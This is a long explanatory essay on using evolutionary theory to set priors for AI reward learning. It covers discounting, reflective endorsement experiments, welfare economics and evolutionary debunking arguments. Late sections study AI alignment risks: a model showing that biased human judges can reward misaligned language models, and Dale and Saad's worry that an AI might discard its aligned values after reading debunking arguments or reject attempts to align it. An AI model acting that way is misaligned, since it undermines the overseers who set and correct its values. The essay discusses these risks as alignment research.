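They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with and without the transformation, and had a larger model judge the results. Excluding ties, the judge found the transformed version more harmless in 75 percent of comparisons and more helpful in 52 percent. When they removed the curve that gives diminishing returns and kept the double penalty for bad answers, the figures were 65 and 60 percent, almost the same on average. When they removed the double penalty and kept the curve, the model became evasive and its helpfulness figure fell to 7 percent. The penalty therefore matters far more than the curve.

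The logarithm is the same utility function that evolutionary models derive for offspring under fully shared risk, but the match is a coincidence. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose their settings by trying a small set of values and keeping the best. The evolutionary derivations also rely on food and offspring having a natural zero. Reward scores that come from comparisons have none, so the point where the penalty starts depends on how the developer scales them.

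### Starting from mammalian emotions

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose something closer to a true evolutionary prior over rewards. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural development. For the mammalian part, they use the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's list of seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. A learner would begin with these and refine them by watching people. It should then need fewer examples, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

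In one example, a household robot knows that a family needs nutritious food, so it cooks the family's pet. If the robot's prior included care, it would consider, before seeing any evidence, that people might value an animal as a companion. People with conflicting demands could also have underlying wants in common. If one friend asks for Indian food because it is spicy and the other asks for Italian because of the noodles, a Thai restaurant may suit both.

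The proposal lists kinds of wants without specifying their strengths, which suits the evidence better than fixed numbers would. It doesn't settle which of these wants a system should serve. The list includes rage as well as care, and a person who wants help keeping their temper would count rage as an error. Sarma and Hay don't test the proposal in the article, but they suggest comparing the goals that a learner infers from videos of people with those it infers from videos of other mammals. Their follow-up, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), acknowledges major controversies in the fields it draws on, and *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) keeps the same seven systems.

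### An evolutionary model of the judge

Evolutionary mathematics can also describe the training process. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) models human feedback as a game between two language models that compete for a judge's approval. Each can be aligned or misaligned. If only one is aligned, the judge picks it with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the chance of a mistake. If both behave the same way, the judge may still favour one, for instance because of its style. Strategies that do better than average then spread, as successful types do in a population.

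With a fair judge, both models end up aligned. Suppose instead that the judge mistakenly picks a misaligned answer over an aligned one 10 percent of the time (ε = 0.1), and picks model 1 only 5 percent of the time when both are aligned. Model 1 then does better by being misaligned, because it wins 10 percent of the time instead of 5. If the judge is fair between two misaligned answers, model 2 stays aligned and the outcome is stable. Mattsson states this result for a judge who is equally biased whether both models are aligned or both are misaligned, but the payoffs don't support it in that case. Model 2 would win 95 percent of the time by also being misaligned and only 90 percent by staying aligned, so neither model would settle on one strategy.

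Either way, a biased judge can undo the incentive to be aligned. The model doesn't specify which biases people have, so it supplies no prior, but it does show the harm in leaving the judge's bias out of the choice model. Lambert describes training on human preferences as largely about the style of language and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so feedback often concerns features that could mislead a judge.

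### Checks that would expose a bad prior

The simplest check compares the prior with the data before combining them. In the discount-rate illustration, under the narrow prior, the measured rate should be near 5 percent, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 5²) = 5.4 points. The measurement of 25 percent is 3.7 standard deviations away, and a gap that large should occur about once in 5,000 cases if the prior is right. Under the wide prior, the measurement is only 1.8 standard deviations away. A designer who found many people as far from the narrow prior as this one should widen it or move its mean.

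The designer can test the learner's predictions on choices held out of training. If the person can take 100 dollars today or 115 in a year, an estimated discount rate of 7.8 percent predicts waiting, and a rate of 21 percent predicts taking the money now. The designer should test many people and check the results separately by age, income and country, because a prior can be right on average and badly wrong for one group. The test set also has to be large. When Bourgin and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 210 problems from their data, the same model's measured error varied widely between samples.

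Comparing the evolutionary prior with a flat prior shows whether the theory adds anything, and repeating the comparison with more and more data shows how soon its contribution fades. But a flat prior also makes assumptions. A prior that is flat over discount rates from 0 to 100 percent gives a 10 percent probability to rates below 10 percent, while one that is flat over the corresponding discount factors, from 0.5 to 1, gives those same rates 18 percent. The designer should try both, and should also compare the theory with an equally wide prior based on ordinary survey data.

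Varying the width of the prior shows whether a decision depends on it. If the savings system would recommend the same account at 7.8 percent and at 21 percent, the width doesn't matter for that decision. If the recommendation changes, the system should ask the person or gather more evidence before acting. A designer can also test whether a trait's place in the model matters by moving it from the rewards to the errors, keeping the predicted choices as similar as possible, and seeing which recommendations change.

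Designers can detect a bad choice model by testing it on simulated people whose rewards are known. Chan and colleagues scored learners by the average of −ln P, where P is the probability that the learner gives to the true reward function. With 64 equally likely reward functions and no data, the score is ln 64, or about 4.16. A learner that scores higher than this after watching someone has done worse than if it had kept its prior. The designer should include simulated people whose impatience comes from a belief, an urge or a settled want, to see what happens when the learner assumes the wrong cause.

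For a training rule, the designer should also try replacing the human-like form with an arbitrary curve that handles noisy data equally well. If that curve works as well, the gain came from handling noise. If measured human parameters consistently worked better than other values, and each person's own parameters worked best for that person, the case for the human-like form would be much stronger.

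A prior that passes every test on choices can still lead a system away from what people value. In the illustration, a learner that had found the person's considered rate of 0.5 percent would do worst on held-out choices, because it would predict that the person will wait.

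## What people endorse on reflection

A reward learner that recovers an evolved want serves a person well only if the person endorses that want on reflection. Ordinary choices rarely show whether they do, because someone who gives in to an impulse and regrets it can make the same choices as someone who acts on it gladly. Researchers therefore need other evidence.

### Making reflection measurable

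Researchers can show people that their choices conflict with a principle they accept and let them revise either one, so nobody else has to judge which was right. But people may follow a principle only because an experimenter presented it to them. The method also misses wants that are consistent but that people would rather not have, such as a smoker's steady wish for 20 cigarettes a day.

Asking people to judge for a friend or for the public removes the temptation, since a person who can't resist spending may still advise others to save. But people also have separate attitudes to responsibility and fairness, which can affect these judgments. In the experiment with boxes and a laser, participants became more cautious when 30 other people's stacks copied theirs, but this doesn't show that they thought their solo choices were reckless.

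The judgments people would make with full information come closest to what reflective values are supposed to be, but nobody can be fully informed. Researchers can correct one mistaken belief at a time, for instance by telling students in Michigan that Californians are no more satisfied with life than they are. Other information comes only from experience, which also changes the person. Raising a child teaches someone about parenthood, but may also change what they want.

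In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenged the idea that removing errors would uncover a person's true preferences. They argued that behavioural economists picture each person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, without evidence that such an agent exists. In their example, a person in a cafeteria chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. Perfect memory, attention and self-control wouldn't necessarily change this, because a person can feel more like eating cake when it is at the front without making a reasoning error.

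The objection is strong for tastes of this kind. It is weaker when people call their own choice a mistake, like the gym member who wishes they had exercised, because the correction then comes from them and not from a theory about an inner agent. A learner should still allow that reflection may give no single answer.

### Rules for choosing between gambles

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people regard violations of standard axioms of choice as errors. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw each axiom as a simple rule about coloured circles, which stood for gambles with prizes of up to 30 dollars. They decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that either decision could affect their earnings.

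They then faced 33 sets of gambles, many of them taken from earlier studies in which people had broken these rules. Finally, the researchers showed them each conflict between a rule they had wanted and the gambles they had chosen. Participants could change their gambles, give up the rule, do both or do nothing. In the table, "Broke it" gives the share of those who wanted a rule who broke it at least once, and the last three columns give shares of all conflicts:

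| Rule | Wanted it | Broke it | Changed gambles to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an unchosen option doesn't change the choice | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency: the same options lead to the same choice | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
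| Dominance: a gamble with better chances at every prize level wins | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence: mixing both gambles with a third doesn't change the choice | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that both gambles share doesn't change the choice | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

Across all six rules, participants changed their gambles in 47 percent of conflicts, gave up the rule in 13 percent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent. People who wanted to follow a rule broke it in 30 percent of the relevant choices, and people who didn't broke it in 24 percent, but the difference was not significant. A learner given only the gambles could not have identified who wanted to follow the rule.

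Some participants may have left conflicts unresolved only because they were tired. In a version where declining a rule cost a dollar, people accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33 percent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 percent of their last.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each rule, such as "if A beats B and B beats C, then C beats A", to check whether people would accept any rule they were shown. On average, only 11 percent of participants wanted an opposite rule. When people resolved a conflict between their gambles and an opposite rule, they changed the gambles to fit the rule 36 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the standard rules. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the criticism that such odd alternatives may have made the standard rules look artificially attractive.

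Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data so that participants with many conflicts didn't count for more than others. Only transitivity and irrelevant alternatives showed significantly more revisions towards the standard rule than towards its opposite. The researchers then repeated the test of irrelevant alternatives online with 451 people, and the result held up. Of these people, 78 percent wanted the standard rule, but 51 percent wanted its opposite, so many may have accepted rules without thinking much about them. Those who broke the standard rule corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, leaving most in place, compared with 7 percent for the opposite rule.

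The lack of a difference for the consistency rule is weak evidence, because participants broke the opposite rule only seven times. The evidence on the independence axiom is more informative. Bayle and colleagues suggest both that people reject the axiom and that they find it too complex to notice when they break it. These explanations have opposite implications for a learner, and either could explain the large share of unresolved conflicts.

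An online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck with 500 people gives some reason to doubt that careful thought leads everyone to accept the independence axiom. Participants also solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers, a common test of whether people stop to think. When their gambles conflicted with the axiom, participants with below-average scores changed their gambles 36 percent of the time and gave up the axiom 17 percent of the time. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 percent. If more reflective people were more committed to the axiom, the high scorers should have changed their gambles more often and given up the axiom less often.

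These experiments test the structure of people's attitudes to risk but not how cautious they are, since a timid person and a bold one can both follow all six rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck chose gambles that would produce violations, so their results can't show whether revision makes people more or less cautious in general. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) measures risk aversion itself, using a similar procedure in which people reconsider choices that conflict with expected utility theory.

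The experiments also did not test the aversion to shared risk that evolutionary models predict. In Robson's example, selection favours a gamble between 8.5 and 1 offspring that is drawn separately for each individual over a gamble between 9 and 1 in which everyone gets the same outcome. A person who made the same choice with dollars would break the dominance rule, which 90 percent of participants wanted to follow. That person might reply that the rule ignores what happens to everyone else, which they care about. Researchers could test whether people would say this by showing them the conflict.

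### Impatience in private and in public

People disown some of their impatience by arranging to restrain it. Savers do this when they put their Christmas money in an account that stays closed until December. The earlier plan isn't necessarily wiser, because a person may not have foreseen in January how much they would need a summer holiday. But if they wanted to save in January and wish in December that they had, the urge to spend in July conflicts with what they wanted both before and after, which is fairly good evidence against serving it.

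It is harder to find out whether people endorse a steady discount rate. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on how governments should weigh the future. The question concerned public projects with effects over more than a hundred years. Many governments use a formula called the Ramsey rule:

discount rate = pure time preference + η × growth rate of consumption

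The number η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Even with no pure time preference, a government that expects its citizens' descendants to be richer gives less weight to an extra dollar for them. The experts' most common answer for pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5 percent a year and the mean was 1.1 percent. If η is 1 and consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year, these answers have the following effect on a million dollars of damage a century from now:

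| Pure time preference | Discount rate | Value of the damage today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (most common answer) | 1.5% | $226,000 |
| 0.5% (median) | 2.0% | $138,000 |
| 1.1% (mean) | 2.6% | $77,000 |
| 5.5% (Robson and Robalino's evolved rate) | 7.0% | $1,200 |

The experts' typical answers are therefore far below the highest evolved rate, and most are also below the lower evolutionary estimates of about 2 percent. Their answers for the overall discount rate ranged from 0 to 10 percent, with a median of 2 percent. More than three quarters found 2 percent acceptable. Most departed from the Ramsey rule, often because of uncertainty about growth or other ideas of fairness between generations.

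Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about whether governments should adopt people's private impatience when setting climate policy. Stern derived a central discount rate of 1.4 percent from ethical principles, while Nordhaus derived a long-term rate of 4.5 percent from the returns that people actually require. A million dollars of damage in a century is worth about 249,000 dollars today at Stern's rate and about 12,000 at Nordhaus's.

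One argument for Nordhaus's approach is that a government that ignores market returns may choose a project that leaves future generations less than an ordinary investment would. Another is that ignoring those returns lets officials overrule the public's own trade-offs. The argument for Stern's approach is that people who spend their savings early bear the consequences themselves, whereas much of the damage from climate change falls on people who have no say because they aren't yet born, and being impatient about one's own life doesn't give anyone authority over theirs. The experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues gave more weight on average to ethical considerations than to market evidence, but most wanted to use both.

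The argument about unborn people doesn't carry over to a system that manages one person's savings, because the person who spends is also the person who goes without. The survey doesn't show what rate its experts would endorse for their own lives. Robson and Szentes's theory of social discounting predicts that people will be more patient when they choose together. If the theory is right, low rates for public projects may partly reflect a second evolved attitude rather than careful thought.

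The evolutionary derivation of discounting suggests which part of it a person might keep on reflection. Of Robson and Robalino's 5.5 percent discount rate, 2 points reflect the risk of dying and 3.5 reflect population growth between disasters. A person has a reason to discount for the risk of death, although for young adults in rich countries that risk is now far below 2 percent. Ancestral population growth gives nobody today a reason to neglect their old age. Researchers could explain this to people and see whether their stated preferences changed.

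### Should happiness correct decisions?

Schkade and Kahneman's study of California suggests that if people expect a move to make them happier than it does, a system could correct for this simply by replacing the utility that guides their decisions with the utility they later experience. Kahneman proposed in 1999 that a person's welfare is the sum of how good they feel from moment to moment.

Robson and Samuelson reply that each utility guides a different decision well, and Robson and Robalino call adaptation "the biologically optimal response to limited perceptual accuracy". This is a good reason not to treat the gap as proof of a mistake. But "optimal" here means best for fitness, so the argument doesn't show that moving to California is good for the person who moves.

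In *Utility and Happiness*, Kimball and Willis (2023) reject the idea that feelings measure how well people are getting what they want. They divide happiness into elation, a short-lived response to news about how life is going, and a longer-lasting baseline mood. In their view, baseline mood is one good among others, like health or entertainment, and people often sacrifice it "knowingly and without regret" for another goal. Someone who spends years caring for a sick parent may feel worse every day and still be sure they chose rightly. A system that steered them towards a better mood would override their considered judgement.

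Adaptation makes happiness an even less suitable target. If people got completely used to paralysis, a system that maximised average happiness over a lifetime would have almost no reason to prevent a paralysing accident, though most people would surely want it to.

Later feelings can still reveal a mistake. A person who accepted a long commute for better pay may later say that they wouldn't take the job again. Their regret is better evidence of a mistake than the drop in happiness alone, because they have taken the extra pay into account. Counting how often people regret such trades after living with them would do more to settle the dispute than measuring the gap again.

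### Evolved utility as a measure of welfare

In *Biological welfare economics*, Burnham and Phelan (2023) argue more generally against relying on people's utility. They argue that natural selection shaped human feelings only to raise reproductive success relative to others, and did so in environments very different from modern ones. They conclude that people's preferences are a poor basis for judging how well a society is doing.

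Burnham and Phelan describe women whose pain during childbirth was so intense that they wanted to die. They cite evidence that parents are no happier than people without children, and explain the willingness to endure labour by our descent from people who reproduced. They also quote heroin users who describe extraordinary pleasure. The drug triggers a reward system that once responded to useful behaviour, and Burnham and Phelan think that even addicts would be better off if the world forgot how to make fentanyl. They also describe a girl born unable to feel pain, who permanently scratched one of her eyes and cracked most of her teeth as a toddler.

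These are good reasons not to equate welfare with pleasure and the absence of pain. Childbirth is a weaker objection to economists who infer utility from choices, because their view allows for a woman to want a child even though she expects a painful labour. Childbirth also counts against a general distrust of evolved wants, because the wish for children is about as closely tied to reproduction as a want can be, and most parents endorse it on reflection.

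Heroin is a harder case for those economists, because addicts choose the drug. To show that the choice is bad, Burnham and Phelan point out that virtually everyone would consider it unwise. That is a reflective judgement, made by people whose minds also evolved. The case therefore supports using reflection to sort evolved wants rather than setting them all aside. Burnham and Phelan acknowledge that biology offers no replacement for the standard they criticise. Whether an evolutionary origin can discredit a want by itself is a separate philosophical question.

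### Gains in rank

Burnham and Phelan also imagine a country that gives half its people extra food, cars and appliances and takes nothing from the rest. Economists would usually call this an improvement, since some people gain and nobody loses. Burnham and Phelan disagree because people care about their relative position, so one person's gain almost always hurts someone else. Their objection treats envy as a real harm, which is in tension with their claim that evolved feelings are a poor measure of welfare.

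The usual reason for leaving rank out of a measure of welfare is that whenever one person moves up, someone else moves down, so the gains and losses cancel out. If two neighbours each spend an extra 5,000 dollars on a car to outdo the other, they end up level, and neither gains any rank from the spending.

One neighbour's gain in rank is the other's loss, but the two may not value rank equally. If being ahead is worth 3 units of utility to one and 1 to the other, total utility depends on which of them is ahead. People can also compare themselves within different groups, so one neighbour can be the best singer in a choir while the other is the best player in a chess club. Rank can also bring respect, and a system that ignored rank would leave out something many people say they want.

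A planner who counts people's desire for rank would sometimes have a reason to discourage competition for it. Suppose two neighbours each want a more expensive car. Each purchase would harm the other neighbour by lowering their rank, so the planner would have a reason to discourage both, perhaps with a tax on luxury cars. A planner who ignored rank would miss this harm, and a system that served only one of the neighbours would have no reason to discourage both purchases.

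It is unclear how much concern with rank survives reflection. About half of the people in Solnick and Hemenway's survey preferred being ahead of others in a world with lower incomes to being behind in a world with higher incomes. To test whether they endorse this choice on reflection, one could point out that it makes everyone poorer and ask whether they still stand by it. Burnham and Phelan retell a folk tale in which a god offers a farmer any wish, on condition that each neighbour gets twice as much. The farmer asks to lose an eye. Few people would defend the farmer's choice, but many might defend wanting their colleagues' respect. A learner should therefore distinguish the desire to be valued from the desire to see others do badly.

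### Traits people keep and traits they disown

People's concern for others may also differ from the concern they endorse. Alger and Weibull's theory predicts that people will be more moral towards relatives and recognizable members of their own group. Selection could favour both putting one's own children first and cheating a stranger for belonging to another group, and for the same reason, but many people would defend the first and fewer would defend the second. The games that van Leeuwen and Alger studied measure how people treat strangers, but not how people think they should treat them.

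The evidence is stronger for some traits than for others:

| Evolved trait | Result of reflection | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting food, company and children | Most people keep these wants | How strong people would like each want to be |
| Urges that overturn earlier plans | People often disown them | When people would accept help they hadn't asked for |
| Steady discounting of the future | Experts reject most of it for public decisions | What people endorse for their own lives |
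| Choices that depend on the surrounding options | Some people correct them | Whether people also disown reference points such as last year's income |
| Caution about risk | Unclear | Whether people become bolder or more cautious after reflection |
| Aversion to shared luck | Untested in these studies | Whether people would defend it against the dominance rule |
| Concern with rank | Probably mixed | Whether people still want rank when its cost to others is clear |
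| Favouring relatives and one's own group | Probably mixed | Which groups people think deserve special treatment |

The fourth premise, that a learner should recover the evolved form of a preference, is therefore most secure for broad wants, but almost everyone already knows that people have these, so evolutionary theory adds little. The premise is least secure for particular discount rates and degrees of caution, where the theory would add most. A savings system could ask a person in a calm moment how patient they want to be and whether it should hold them to the answer. It would have to ask rather than infer this from their choices, because Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants broke the rules they wanted to follow about as often as the rules they didn't.

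## Whether an evolutionary origin supports or discredits a value

Most parents put their own children before other people's, and natural selection explains this well. The explanation could support the preference, because it suggests that the preference is deep-seated and will last, or discredit it, because selection would have favoured it whether or not it was right. One proposal for AI alignment defines human values as evolved preferences of this kind. Philosophers who use evolutionary debunking arguments hold nearly the opposite view, that a value loses its justification if selection produced it regardless of whether it is correct.

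### Evolved preferences as the definition of human values

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish they were. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and act on the wants that converged. Nobody has shown that people's wants would converge, or that only one answer is possible. Yudkowsky reportedly soon considered the proposal obsolete.

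*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (Dearnaley, 2025) offers another definition of human values, for AI systems that already have the goal of learning them. It defines them as the evolved adaptations that determine which outcomes people prefer, including a liking for flowers, mild weather, honesty and a degree of freedom. Some serve a person's own reproduction and that of close relatives, such as the wish to own all the money in the town's banks. Others are compromises that let a group cooperate, such as the sense of fairness that leads everyone else to punish a bank robber.

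These values don't fully specify a utility function, because they leave many pairs of outcomes unranked. Suppose people's shared intuitions rank peace above war and health above sickness, but don't rank any other pair. Six of the 24 possible rankings of these four outcomes are consistent with those intuitions. Dearnaley would accept an AI with any utility function that agrees with the shared intuitions on the pairs they rank.

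Dearnaley claims that this definition improves on Yudkowsky's because scientists can investigate evolved preferences with an existing theory, without first settling questions that philosophers have disputed for millennia. The theory also explains some errors, such as the love of sugar and fat, which evolved in conditions very different from today's and now leads to diabetes and heart attacks. Dearnaley acknowledges that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible hypotheses that are hard to test, and offers the field only as a definition of the target and a place to start. But the definition is no clearer than the boundary between adaptations and everything else, and nobody can yet say how much of a learned value, such as a religious faith, counts as an adaptation.

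Readers of the proposal objected that human values conflict, and that they include ambition and a taste for dominance, which would be dangerous in an AI. Dearnaley replies that the definition covers only the values that the great majority share and leaves the rest open. It can also include conditional values. For example, if people who grow up in danger reliably care more about social cohesion, that tendency may be an adaptation. Dearnaley answers the worry about dangerous drives by saying that an aligned AI would protect human lives without wanting to protect its own. Restricting the definition to shared values avoids much of the conflict but makes the definition much less useful as a guide, because people most need help with the choices they disagree about. Dearnaley also doesn't specify what an AI should do if 2 to 4 percent of people inherit different values.

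Another objection is that evolved values favour one's own group, while concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley replies that in a connected world of eight billion people, many of them in nuclear-armed alliances, the sensible "tribe" is the whole species and its pets, and that the instinct to see the tribe as a small group is now maladaptive. This is a good argument for universal concern, but it relies on thinking about consequences and letting the wish to survive override a narrower loyalty, rather than on people's evolved intuitions about who belongs.

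Another reader pointed out that such corrections are close to what Yudkowsky proposed, and Dearnaley largely agrees. When evolved values do serious harm in modern conditions and there is no easy fix, such as a better weight-loss drug, Dearnaley thinks the AI should discuss with people what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and "also were more evolved". Dearnaley regards the ability to reflect and override an instinct as an adaptation too, so extrapolation becomes part of the evolutionary definition. Imagining further evolution is harder to defend, because a man better adapted to modern conditions might be eager to donate sperm as often as possible, and few men would accept this as a correction of their values.

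### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Debunking arguments start from the way a belief arose. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A person believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave them a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief may still be true, but the person has lost their justification for it.

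Bayes' rule makes the reasoning precise. Suppose a person thinks it 50 percent likely that parents ought to put their own children first, and then considers their strong intuition that this is true. Suppose also that they would have this intuition with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. The intuition then raises the probability of the claim to 90 percent. But if selection would produce the intuition with probability 0.9 whether or not the claim were true, the probability of the claim stays at 50 percent.

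Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, applies this kind of reasoning to all values at once. The target is realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of everyone's attitudes, including the attitudes they would have after reflection. The argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on people's judgments about value.
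2. A realist must either deny or accept that this influence is related to the independent truth about value.
3. If there is no relation, most of these judgments are probably mistaken, which is hard to believe.
4. If there is a relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who could perceive the truth about value, which is a poor scientific explanation.

It follows that realism is unacceptable either way.

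The pattern of human judgments is evidence that selection influenced them. Across cultures, people tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should return favours. Creatures that made the opposite judgments would have left few descendants, and those judgments are rare. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street suggests that selection acted on basic tendencies like these, and that people's considered judgments grew out of them. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, they would probably think differently about infanticide.

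If selection had no connection with the truth about value, following evolved judgments would be like sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides set the course. Street argues that reflection would not solve this problem, because people can test a value only against their other values, which selection also influenced.

The alternative is that ancestors who perceived the truth about value had more descendants, as those who noticed predators did. Street prefers the simpler explanation that parents who valued their children looked after them and so had more surviving children. It doesn't assume any independent truths about value. It also accounts for the widespread tendency to treat outsiders worse, which many people now reject. A realist who rejects that tendency can't explain it as the perception of a truth.

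Street concludes that realism about value is false, but not that nothing matters. If value depends on attitudes, something may be valuable for a person when they would still value it after testing all their values against each other. On this view, selection supplied many of the values that people start from, and no truth about value exists independently of people's attitudes. People can still be wrong about what is valuable. For example, someone who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if they would give up that judgment after testing it against their other values.

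### An argument against egoism alone

Street's argument is global, meaning it covers every value in a domain, while a local debunking argument covers only some. The best-known local argument concerns a problem that the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick could not solve. He found it equally rational to promote only one's own good and to give everyone's good the same weight, although the two principles often conflict.

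De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that evolution resolves the conflict between egoism and impartiality in favour of the latter. They argue that selection explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, which undermines the intuition behind egoism, but doesn't explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own. They attribute that belief to reason, a general ability that helped people survive and also lets them grasp truths of no use for survival. They also cite similar ideas in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism as a sign that thinkers converge on the principle of impartiality.

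Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, replies that de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument undermines its own conclusion. Universal benevolence requires giving equal weight to everyone's good, but it doesn't specify what is good. The belief that pain is bad is among the easiest to explain by selection, since animals that dislike pain avoid injury and tend to leave more descendants. If such an explanation discredits favouring oneself, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad. Benevolence could then promote only goods that selection doesn't explain, such as celibate communion with God. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, but parents can make the same claim about putting their children first.

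Egoism is also an odd target for an evolutionary debunking argument, because selection should have favoured giving priority to oneself and one's relatives, whereas egoism is the view that people have reason to promote only their own good. Kahane notes that such selfishness would have been a poor strategy in small, close communities. Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, agrees that selection should have produced neither pure egoism nor pure impartiality. Crisp adds that even if a bias towards oneself did help people survive, an egoist could reply that arithmetic helped them too, and that its usefulness leads nobody to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12.

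Crisp now leans towards benevolence anyway, finding it hard to see how wasting well-being for no reason could be rational. Crisp can also easily imagine rational beings who give no special weight to their own well-being. Egoism depends, too, on a self that lasts through time, and Crisp has come to doubt that there is one. These reasons are better than the evolutionary one because they don't depend on how either belief arose, so Kahane's objection doesn't apply to them.

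### How far debunking reaches

Global arguments face a similar charge of proving too much. Selection influenced people's sense of what counts as good evidence as well as what is good. The course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common response that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, which is much harder to give up. A debunker can answer that selection favoured sound reasoning because those who reasoned badly about predators were less likely to survive. Survival has no equally clear link to an independent truth about value.

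Some philosophers think selection could still have tracked value. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends a direct link between moral attitudes and moral facts, arguing that the three main objections to it fail. Others propose an indirect link through a third factor. For example, injuries hurt and reduce an animal's chances of reproducing, so selection gave animals an aversion to pain. If pain is bad, selection led people to the true belief that it is, without being sensitive to whether that belief was true. This reply assumes that pain is bad, which is part of what the debunker questions. But Kahane notes that people also can't show their eyesight is reliable without relying on some of what they see. If it is legitimate to assume the value in question, parents can defend putting their own children first in the same way.

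A debunking argument against realism does not apply to the view that values depend on attitudes. Street argues that even the badness of pain depends on attitudes. If a drug made a patient enjoy the sensation of a broken leg, the sensation itself would no longer give the patient a reason to stop it, although they would still have reason to let the leg heal.

A value's origin can still matter on such a view. Dale and Saad imagine a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would give up this belief if they knew all the facts, including how it evolved. If value depends on what people would accept with full information, the belief is mistaken. The same applies to the reflective values that a reward learner might aim at. An evolutionary explanation discredits such a value only if learning the explanation would lead the person to give up the value.

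### Debunking and AI alignment

Aligning an AI with human values requires developers to identify values worth serving. If an argument showed that all human values are hopelessly mistaken, this would be impossible. According to Dale and Saad, telling the AI to do whatever is truly right wouldn't help, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgment. However, they consider arguments against all human values the least plausible, and more modest arguments leave developers room to correct a value or hold it with less confidence.

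Debunking also matters for choosing what an AI should aim for, even if developers decide simply to follow human preferences. People may want an AI to take the origins of their values into account, and developers have to decide whose preferences count. If people would exclude digital minds only because of a bias that evolved in response to the partners available to their ancestors, the origin of that bias would weaken the case for the exclusion.

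A capable AI may also come across these arguments on its own. Even if inverse reinforcement learning gave it exactly the right values, it might abandon them after reading Street. Dale and Saad doubt that developers can hide the arguments, because the ideas behind them are scattered throughout the training data. An AI that noticed the arguments were missing might even infer that they were good. Training an AI to respond to some of them is also risky. An AI that learned to reject favouritism towards one's own species might go on to reject the special concern people have for friends and family. It might also seek out arguments for replacing its values with ones that are easier to satisfy. And since people chose its values, it could apply the same reasoning to any attempt to align it.

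Human feedback gives little protection, because few people have practice judging such arguments. Dale and Saad would rather train an AI to ask for approval before any high-stakes action and to err on the side of changing its values too little. Their reason is that a mistaken change could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't be enough to make a dangerous AI safe.

They also propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks. No member can act alone, and the parliament acts only when its members largely agree, so an argument that misleads one member should lead to inaction. In their example, developers fine-tune three copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to reason as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common-sense morality. The developers then invent evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons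 unrelated to moral truth. The members vote on whether to kill a fictional person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and the parliament passes the test if at least one member votes against it.

Dale and Saad report no results from such a test. The protection depends on how independent the members are. If each member accepts a bad argument 5 percent of the time, all three accept it about once in 8,000 cases when their mistakes are independent, but once in 20 when they always make the same mistakes. Copies of one model probably share many weaknesses, even after different fine-tuning. Requiring unanimity also blocks good actions. If each member independently approves a good action 80 percent of the time, all three approve only 51 percent of good actions. Dale and Saad suggest adjusting the level of agreement required, and they acknowledge that the approach is much less appealing where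 inaction is dangerous, as in motorway driving.

### Evidence of a want and a reason to serve it

The fact that natural selection favoured a desire can be evidence that people have it without being a reason to promote it. If selection strongly favoured parents who protected their children, a reward learner should expect most parents to want to protect theirs. Whether the learner should help them depends on what is good about protecting children, or on whether parents endorse the desire. Selection also favoured hostility towards outsiders in some conditions, so a learner should expect to find some hostility, but should not treat its evolutionary origin as a reason to encourage it.

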